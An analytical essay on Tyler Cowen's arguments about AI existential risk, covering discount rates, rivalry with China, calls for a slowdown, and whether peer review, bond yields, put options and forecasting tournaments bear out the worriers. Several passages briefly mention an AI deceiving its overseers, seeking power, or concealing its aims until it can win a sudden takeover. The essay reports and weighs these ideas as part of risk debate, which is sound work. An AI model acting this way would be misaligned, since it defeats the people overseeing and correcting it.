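People who worry about extinction often argue that it would not only kill everyone alive but also prevent all future generations from existing. Cowen accepted the moral premise of that argument as the guest in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018). Wiblin was then director of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do the most good, and a longtime leader in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping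 others. Part of that movement works on existential risk. In a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews, quoted in *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), Cowen wondered how the worry about AI had become intertwined with the rest of effective altruism.

Economists usually discount the future, which means they give a benefit less weight the later it comes. Cowen told Wiblin that this makes sense for a company's cash flow but not for human well-being. At a discount rate of 5 or 7 percent, he said, a nickel today can be worth more than saving the world a few hundred years from now. He thinks the right rate for well-being is about zero.

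He bases his case for growth on this. If people a thousand years ago had accepted growth a percentage point lower, he said, we would all be in extreme poverty now. Even after just a century, an economy that grows at 1.2 percent a year instead of 2.2 percent is only a little over a third of the size it would have been.

A zero discount rate makes extinction much worse too, but Cowen doesn't expect the future to be very long. When Wiblin asked for the expected number of future people, Cowen imagined an average of ten billion on Earth "lasting for centuries, but not lasting for 50,000 years". He called this his modal prediction, meaning the outcome he thinks most likely. The expected number is an average across all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. If people live for 80 years, then ten billion at a time for 500 years makes about 62 billion lives, and 50,000 years makes more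 than six trillion. Someone who gave the longer future just a 5 percent chance would expect about 370 billion lives, six times the modal figure. So Cowen can be right about the most likely outcome and still underestimate how many future lives extinction would prevent.

Even a 500-year future is long enough to make caution worthwhile in principle. If a pause in AI development delayed all later progress by one year, humanity would have one more year at today's standard of living and one fewer at the highest. Cowen told Wiblin that technology might make life about twice as good, so the loss would equal roughly one year at today's standard, or at most a five-hundredth of the future's total value. On those figures, a pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

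That calculation assumes that the pause ends on time and lowers the risk. If the pause turned into a permanent habit of blocking new technology, Cowen's example of the thousand years of slower growth would apply. So his moral views don't rule out a pause, and his case against one depends much more on what he thinks other countries would do in the meantime.

### Rivalry with China

In the March essay, Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that the stability of recent decades is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". He therefore asks "do we at least get something for our trouble?" rather than whether to go ahead.

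Cowen thinks AI makes intelligence more freely available and can help with other existential risks. Because the United States was ahead in AI, he thought the technology might also prolong American dominance a little, which he considers critically important. If Americans waited, they might end up with "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem". He saw no prospect of international cooperation, because countries couldn't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. Two years later, he similarly told Clark on the show that he expected no meaningful agreement on the hard parts of AI.

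This economist's argument about the margin compares the danger if America continues with the danger if America stops and China doesn't. A p(doom) doesn't measure that difference. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if America leads and 12 percent if China does. Stopping alone would then raise the risk by two percentage points. It would also raise the risk if the figures were 1 percent and 1.2 percent. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can agree on whether America should stop alone, so Cowen can make his case without giving a number.

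Alexander wanted a number anyway. He complained that the phrase "distant possibility" lets Cowen sound as though he takes the risk seriously while telling people not to worry. The complaint is stronger when a joint slowdown is possible, because how much to give up for one depends on the size of the risk. If both countries could cut a 10 percent risk to 1 percent by slowing down together, they should give up a great deal to do it, but much less if the risk were a tenth of a percent to begin with.

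Whether governments could agree to a treaty also depends on how large they think the danger is. Cowen's examples are discouraging because a country that cheats on a trade deal may profit from it. But no country would gain from being first to build something that kills its own people too. If both governments believed the danger was that large, each would have a reason to stop even if it didn't trust the other. Cowen's pessimism about treaties therefore depends partly on governments continuing to think the risk is small, or at least smaller than the risk of coming second.

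Mowshowitz accepted that there might be no good way out of the rivalry. He offered figures that he didn't endorse, a 50 percent chance of death if America builds the most powerful AI quickly and 75 percent if China does. He said that going ahead might then be the better choice, but that people should know the odds when they make it. He added that assuming a deal is impossible makes the race faster. As for the plane, if everyone has to board one eventually, he would spend the time before takeoff making it safer.

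He has a point, because Cowen's essay treats the end of stability as one thing when it has several causes. A war over Taiwan could start no matter what AI companies do, but AI companies and the governments that regulate them have some control over how fast the companies build more powerful systems. Upheaval is coming, but that doesn't show that AI has to advance at full speed.

### State power and the calls for a slowdown

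Cowen also distrusts the proposed remedies for AI risk. In May 2023 he discussed AI on *EconTalk*, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) reproduced in the blog post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

The concern is reasonable, because to stop AI development everywhere, governments would have to know who owns large amounts of computing power and what they do with it, and punish people who refused to comply. Such powers could outlast the emergency. But the concern is hard to reconcile with Cowen's hope that AI will extend American dominance, since that would also make a government more powerful. Alexander took the opposite view of regulation, partly as a joke. Cowen had written that America designed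 or tolerated its decentralized society so that it could take the plunge. Alexander replied that America had really designed a society that excels at strangling innovation, and that for once this might save the world.

Cowen agrees with some of that diagnosis. According to a keynote summary in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he still expected "human bottlenecks" to limit AI's effect on growth to about half a percentage point. But those bottlenecks slow the use of AI more than its development, so they would delay the benefits but not necessarily the systems that worry people.

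In September 2026, some of the people who run those companies asked for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for one in an essay and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Dave Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Just before Amodei's call, on September 10, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) wrote in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that Cowen was still challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could use.

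Amodei's proposal weakens one part of Cowen's argument, the idea that nobody inside the United States can slow down. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and make serious harm more likely, and the support from Altman and Musk suggests that competitors might accept a common limit if it bound all of them. The proposal doesn't affect the part of the argument about China, because three American executives can't make promises on China's behalf.

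Karpf disagrees with Cowen at a more basic level. He writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation shapes what companies find profitable. But he doesn't want Amodei to set the pace of AI development, because Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. Karpf doesn't trust the companies to enforce a slowdown, and Cowen is wary of giving the government the power to do so.

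## Peer review, markets and forecasters as tests of the case

In the 2025 retrospective, the listener who complained that Cowen and Mowshowitz talked past each other asked what would make the dialogue on AI risk more productive. According to the transcript, Cowen answered that worried people won't put their arguments through peer review, that market prices don't reflect what they claim, and that even the superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly disagree with them. He therefore said the "burden of proof is on them".

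This is a better challenge than his argument that nobody can predict AI's long-run effects, because evidence could answer it. The two are also hard to combine, because if nobody can foresee the long run, bond traders and superforecasters can't either, and their lack of alarm shouldn't reassure anyone. Perhaps Cowen means only that the worriers fail by the usual standards, not that those standards are reliable.

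The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and how heavy it should be depends on what people worried about AI propose. A worldwide halt to AI development needs a stronger case than a research budget does. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, shares Cowen's starting principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. But he knows of no decisive argument against that prediction, and he thinks the chance that it is right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

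### Peer review

Cowen wants the worriers to write research papers, submit them to referees and build a literature, because that is how a field finds out which questions are critical. He cited climate science as an example, saying that after years of refereeing, the case for warming has held up with support from many sources, while the claim that its costs are going up looks much weaker. He doesn't believe "weird blog commentators" could have made that distinction.

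Holmes objected to insisting on a slower, traditional form when AI moves fast and the debate already happens in online essays. Cowen said the people making the case should do both. He guessed that Yudkowsky had been making his argument for 15 or 20 years, which is long enough to get it through a journal. Cowen had told philanthropists that such a project would be cheap, and had volunteered to referee some papers for free. "I'm still waiting for the phone to ring," he said. He suspected that some key figures, though sincere, are insecure about their arguments and don't want the scrutiny.

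A simpler explanation is that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz aren't academics, so a journal article does little for their careers. They are also trying to persuade AI developers and governments, few of whom wait for journal articles. Cowen's case against the worriers also appeared on a blog and podcasts.

He was also wrong that the worriers "still refuse" to publish. In 2024 the journal *Science* published a policy article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, which warned that unchecked AI development could end in human extinction. The same year ICLR, a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference, accepted a paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, which argued that present training methods could teach a very capable AI to deceive its overseers, pursue unintended goals and seek power. Philosophers have published on both sides. Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro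 and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reviewed the arguments for catastrophe in *Philosophy Compass*, and David Thorstad argued in *Philosophical Studies* against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively.

Economists have contributed less on whether AI would turn against people. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) described economic analysis of the alignment problem as limited and named three exceptions. More economists have asked how much safety is worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society invests far too little in safety, though the results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes up the same question. But such work can't persuade someone who doubts the danger, because it assumes a danger and calculates what people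 should pay to reduce it.

This work is a literature, but not yet the kind Cowen described. Climate researchers measure the same quantities by different methods and argue over the differences. Papers on AI catastrophe mostly defend or attack a line of reasoning, and the *Science* article is a statement of expert judgment rather than a test. Referees can check whether the reasoning is valid, and they can check experiments on whether AI systems acquire the aims their developers intended. A body of such experiments, repeated by skeptical groups, would do most to meet Cowen's demand. Referees can do little to check the step in which a superintelligence defeats humanity, since nobody can observe it in advance.

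### What interest rates would show

The case for looking at market prices is more precise than Cowen's remark suggests. Chow and colleagues, who thank him for conversations about their paper, argue that investors who expected either explosive growth or extinction would push up the real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who doubt they will be alive have less reason too. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more. With the risk of extinction as a separate term, the simplest form of the argument is

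r ≈ ρ + h + γg

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra weight people give to consuming now merely because it is sooner.
- h is the chance of extinction in a given year.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- γ (gamma) measures how fast additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

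The table keeps ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1.

| What investors expect | h | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no extinction risk | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Ordinary growth, some extinction risk | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Doubled growth, no extinction risk | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| Explosive growth, no extinction risk | 0% | 30% | 31% |

The last row is the paper's own example. The two middle rows show the main difficulty, which is that a rate of 5 percent could reflect either fear or optimism.

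The size of the effect also depends on how soon people expect the disaster. An investor who expects a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction is very worried, since that adds up to about 45 percent over 30 years. A 10 percent chance over 30 years is about 0.35 percent a year, and if everyone expected that, real rates would be about a third of a percentage point higher. Bond yields move that much for many reasons. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against a market consensus that doom is likely and near, but they are very weak evidence about a p(doom) of 10 percent.

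The link between growth and interest rates has some support. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. They found that real rates are higher when people expect faster growth, and that growth tends to be faster afterward. In theory, the link can fail. If growth becomes more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, and if people care only about how they compare with their neighbors, a boom that lifts everyone gives them no reason to save less. The effect of extinction risk, however, appears in every type of model they considered.

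In the original essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly mistaken. Rates are no longer so low. The US 10-year real yield was 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026, up 1.06 percentage points in a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). So it was probably a little under 2 percent when Cowen recorded his answer.

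If nothing else in the formula changed, that rise would mean investors had raised their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction by about one percentage point. But Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that many market analysts blame heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that economists at AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, found that real yields rose about 0.03 percentage points more on days when big technology companies announced bonds than on other days. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames public deficits instead, because long-term yields barely moved when AI stocks fell in early November.

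Cowen had predicted such a rise in a March 2024 Advisor Perspectives column, *AI Could Have a Surprising Effect on Interest Rates*, arguing that an AI boom would push up real rates because companies would need so much capital. The forecast has held up well, but it weakens his test. He can take low real rates as evidence that markets don't share the worriers' fears, and high ones as evidence of the AI investment boom he expected. He would need to specify what rise, if any, he would accept as a sign of fear.

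### How bonds react to AI news

One way around this problem is to track how bond yields change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors thought each new model brought explosive growth or extinction closer. The falls were largest around releases after which the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site with its own definition of AGI, moved to an earlier date.

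In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, whether disaster or paradise, by about 0.1 percentage points. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025), the first version of the paper, showed that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on bonds, because savings are useless to people who are dead or already have everything they want.

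The Marginal Revolution post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which discusses an earlier version of the paper, answers its title's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi lean toward yes, because AI news moved the yields on bonds that have no direct connection to AI. The fall in yields is evidence against the idea that investors see each AI release as a step toward extinction. But under the same simple model, the fall could also mean that investors expect better AI to slow growth. That would be an odd response to good news, so the model may be missing something.

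Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has proposed a way AI could lower interest rates. In his paper, whose abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labor. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less and want to save. If this is right, job insecurity from AI could lower interest rates while fear of extinction raised them, and the two effects could cancel out.

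Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found a similar pattern in the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. The natural rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the days around AI releases. News about government deficits explains about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. With so much unexplained, nobody can infer a probability of extinction from the level of interest rates.

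### Cowen's investment challenge

Cowen has also asked people worried about AI to bet their own money. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), he quoted an objection from the writer Tom Chivers. Chivers's median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against the market a terrible idea. He also sees a real chance that AI kills everyone, in which case nobody could collect on the bet.

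Cowen's solution was to own stocks and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts. A put gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays off only in a crash. He argued that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of visible catastrophe when holders could cash in before everyone dies. If markets are bad at pricing such risks, the puts are a bargain. Few people who worry about AI buy them, so he suspects that deep down they don't think AI will be so bad.

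Whether the puts are a bargain depends on how much warning there would be. Suppose a put costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 in a crash, which is a fair price if the chance of a crash is 5 percent. Someone who adds one percentage point for AI disasters that would crash the market first should value the put at $6,000 and buy it. But someone who expects AI to conceal its aims until it can win, as in the AI doom argument, has no reason to add anything. Cowen's challenge is therefore fair to people who expect a series of escalating accidents, but not to those who expect a sudden takeover.

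Yglesias replied differently that September, saying that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia, which paid off, and some recommend calls, the opposite of puts, that pay only if the whole stock market rises sharply. They think AI will transform the economy, with some chance of killing everyone, and only the first part is of much use to an investor. He conceded that it is "a little embarrassing" for them to look so much like optimists.

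Cowen had dismissed long positions, meaning bets that prices will rise, because stocks usually earn a normal return even if their owner's theory is wrong. That is a good answer to someone who holds Nvidia stock, but not to someone who buys call options with strike prices far above the current price. Those options expire worthless unless the stock rises sharply. But buying them only shows that someone expects very powerful AI, as Cowen does too, not that they expect extinction.

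Ordinary price comparisons couldn't reveal it either. Andrews and Farboodi point out that if two assets pay out in the same year, the ratio of their prices depends only on the futures in which someone is alive and still wants the money. If a stock and a bond are both worth $100, and investors come to see a 10 percent chance of extinction before either pays, both fall to $90 if nothing else changes, and the ratio stays the same. A calm stock market is therefore good evidence that investors don't expect a long, visible catastrophe, but weak evidence about whether they expect a sudden one.

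### The forecasting tournament

Cowen's claim about superforecasters is largely accurate. The best-known evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They made forecasts, debated them and revised them over four stages. The organizers rewarded accurate predictions and arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

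According to the tournament's report, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the experts' figure is about 0.04 percent a year. By the interest rate formula, that would raise real rates by only 0.04 percentage points, so we can't use bond prices to tell which group is right.

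The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is small but may still be large enough to matter for policy. Given the 500-year future discussed earlier, a one-year pause in AI development is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, roughly half that estimate. The forecasting question also left out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which count as existential risk too.

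By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to what AI achieved.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
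| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But across all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in either group failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. The more accurate participants held similar views on extinction to the less accurate ones. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy is limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to trust. So the superforecasters' errors don't show that the worriers are right, and the superforecasters' reputation is only weak support for their own estimates of the risk.

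Cowen relies on the superforecasters' judgment of how AI might end but, in effect, rejects their judgment of how fast it would improve. He said in the same retrospective that he had called OpenAI's o3 model AGI in 2025, perhaps tongue in cheek but also seriously, because it was largely as good as human experts. On one tournament question, the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That isn't quite the same question, since Bostrom may have a stricter standard than Cowen.

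More recent forecasts of AI progress have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a later survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, and the best result was 40.7 percent. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they again guessed too low, expecting 62 percent when the result was 82. Some individuals have also forecast well over longer periods. Williams notes that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo is now among the most prominent people warning of superintelligence.

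The extinction estimates are also old. Participants stopped updating them on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Since then, AI has advanced much faster than most participants expected. Williams writes that by November 2026, the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every three to four months, and that a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

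How much this should change a low estimate depends on why it was low. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 percent by assuming a 10 percent chance of superintelligence this century and a 3.8 percent chance of disaster if it arrived. Raising the first figure to 90 percent would bring the estimate to 3.4 percent, slightly above the experts' median in 2022. A superforecaster who already expected superintelligence, but trusted people to control it, would have much less reason to change their estimate. The institute hopes to use the next large group of tournament questions, which resolves in 2030, to learn whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold systematically different views on extinction.
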